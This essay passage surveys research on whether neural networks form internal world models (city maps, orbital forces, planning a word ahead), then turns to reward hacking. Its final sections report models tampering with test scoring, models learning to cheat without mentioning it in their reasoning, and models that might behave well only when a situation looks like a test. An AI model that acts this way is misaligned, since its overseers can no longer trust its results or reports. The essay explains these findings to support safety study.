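The network's mistakes came mostly from losing track of its position on the map. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, so when the signal for the right intersection is weak, a wrong one can take over. This happened mainly when the network was still far from its destination on a long journey, a situation that was very rare in training. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with detours rose from 63% to 72%, so losing track of its position explains only part of the network's difficulty with detours.

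The overlap also made many mistakes harmless. Intersections with the same legal turns had similar patterns, so a network that confused two of them could often still make a legal turn and use its record of recent positions to recover. In Othello, the same tendency to group situations by their legal moves had looked like a sign that networks lacked a proper model.

Vafa and colleagues' conclusion holds up better for the network trained on shortest routes than for the one trained on random journeys. In the shortest-routes network, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the taxi's position at only 12.7% of intersections, and the next intersection for only 23.5% of the streets they tested. The network had a usable sense of direction but not much of a map. Its training routes rarely showed what happened after a wrong turn, whereas the random journeys covered the city more fully, much as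 Tolman's unfed rats explored their maze. The difference between the two networks is a reason to be careful about judging all networks by one failure.

### Kepler or Newton?

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits by a force that weakens with the square of the distance from the sun, a law that also applies to many other kinds of motion. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues asked whether a neural network that predicts orbits would also learn the force law that explains them.

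Researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. They then gave it some of the true forces on planets and trained it to predict the rest. A program that searched for a formula to describe the network's answers found a different nonsensical law for each of five sets of solar systems. One made the force depend only on the cosine of the cosine of a planet's or star's mass, not on distance. When the researchers gave a simple comparison program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search applied to its answers recovered Newton's law every time.

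In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an arbitrary code. The network had to learn from examples which intervals were adjacent, and it learned this only roughly. Without a good representation of distance, it could hardly work out a force that depends on distance.

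Liu and colleagues instead gave networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small errors during training, so the networks learned to cope with inaccurate predictions. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because they give the planet's position and roughly its velocity. The force then determines where the planet goes next.

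| Past positions available | How well probes recovered the force | How well probes recovered the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The figures are values of R², which is 1 when a probe's predictions are perfect. The network given two positions seems to calculate something like Newton's force. The network given 100 seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it. It predicted distant positions more accurately, even though an ellipse explains less than a force does about why planets move as they do.

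Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network will do better in situations unlike its training. Their evidence comes from probes, which can show that a quantity is present without showing that the network uses it. Still, their results undermine any general claim that networks of this type can't learn Newtonian forces, since one did when the training setup was changed.

### Planning a word ahead

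Language models produce text one word or part of a word at a time, so it isn't obvious that they plan what comes later. Some models write out a plan before answering. Researchers have also looked for plans that exist only in a model's internal activity.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. They argue that being able to predict a later word from the model's internal activity is not enough, because a probe can also predict the later numbers of a program that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though the program plans nothing.

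Hanna and Ameisen tested how models from the Qwen-3 family continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", a model must already represent the word that comes next, "accountant". The smallest models tested always chose "a", while the one with 14 billion weights was usually right when the answer was "an". Switching off that model's internal representation of words like "accountant" made it less likely to choose "an". Strengthening such representations in models that had failed made those models more likely to choose "an".

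The models planned when choosing "an" before "accountant", and also when choosing between "is" and "are" before the answer to a small sum. A sceptic could say that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, but this explanation is much less plausible for the choice between "is" and "are".

Models differed in whether they made longer plans. Earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had found a representation of the word "rabbit" that shaped a whole line of verse ending in that word. The Qwen-3 models often picked out a rhyme in advance but seldom built the line towards it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested several models, and only Gemma-3-27B had information at the end of a line that both represented a plan and affected what followed. The models that failed these tests are much smaller than today's leading ones, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size, so the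 failures don't show that the leading models lack this ability.

### Two ways to exploit a scoring rule

A network or an evolved program can also score well by exploiting a weakness in the scoring rule. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected many examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). In one, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. The programs still sped up eventually, because they had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's inputs.

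Some mutations happened to make copying depend on an input that differed between the two environments, and the programs with those mutations survived. The result resembles deliberate deception, even though no program had worked out that it was being tested.

Since 2025, evaluators have reported language models that exploit scoring rules by reasoning about them. In June 2025, the evaluation organisation METR described models that were told to improve a piece of software and instead interfered with how the test measured their success. In some cases, the models wrote out how the scorer worked in their reasoning before exploiting it. When METR asked one of the models whether the user would have wanted this, it answered no.

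As in the devaluation tests with rats, timing can help tell the two routes apart. If a model exploits a weakness in a scorer the first time it encounters that scorer, past rewards for that particular trick can't explain it. But earlier training may have rewarded looking for weaknesses in general. In that case, selection would have produced the tendency to look, and the model would have found the trick by reasoning.

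The difference matters when someone repairs the scorer. Programs like Ofria's have to find a new trick through more mutations and failures, while a model that can figure out how the repaired scorer works may find one at once.

Written reasoning is useful evidence of which route a model took, but training can make it less reliable. In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. The penalty had selected against written signs of cheating more effectively than against cheating itself.

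### Why the same score can have different causes

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioral selection model in December 2025 to help predict what will drive a trained AI system. They treat the system's behaviour as the product of "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside it. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it, much as a useful gene spreads through a population.

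Suppose a company trains a model to write programs and scores it on whether the programs pass a set of tests. The model might aim to give users working software, or only to pass the tests. It might want influence after training and expect good scores to help it get this. Or it might have narrower habits that together produce good programs. The table shows what the model would do in each case if it noticed a fault in a program it had written.

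| What drives the model | The tests would catch the fault | The tests would miss the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Giving users working software | Fixes it | Fixes it |
| Passing the tests | Fixes it | Leaves it |
| Gaining influence later | Fixes it | Does whatever it expects will bring more influence |
| A collection of habits | Fixes it | Depends on which habits the situation triggers |

If the tests catch every fault during training, all four patterns get the same score, so training can't select between them by behaviour. The outcome then depends on which patterns the network forms most easily and which appear first. Such differences can matter a lot. In Liu and colleagues' networks, changing how many past positions a network could use was enough to change its internal model.

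If the tests are flawed, training can favour a pattern that nobody intended. Suppose 5% of the tasks are too hard for the model to do properly, but have tests that a faulty program can pass. A pattern directed only at passing the tests can score 100%, while one directed at giving users working software scores 95%. If the two patterns' shares of influence followed the replicator equation, the test-passing pattern's share would grow from 1% to 50% in about 90 rounds. Real training is more complicated, partly because one network can contain both patterns and use them in different situations.

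The patterns can lead to different actions after training even if they scored the same throughout it. A user may ask for a program that has no tests, or a case may arise, unlike any in training, in which passing the tests and serving the user require different actions. Similarly, the birds' snow rule and a model of the river gave the same nesting site until people built the dam.

Researchers can try to create such a situation in advance, or change a network's internal states and see how its behaviour responds, as Bush and Beckmann did with their colleagues. Creating the situation works less well with a model that can recognise a test. If the model has a goal that gaining influence later would serve, it has a reason to behave well whenever a situation looks like a test, so its good behaviour may not continue in ordinary use.
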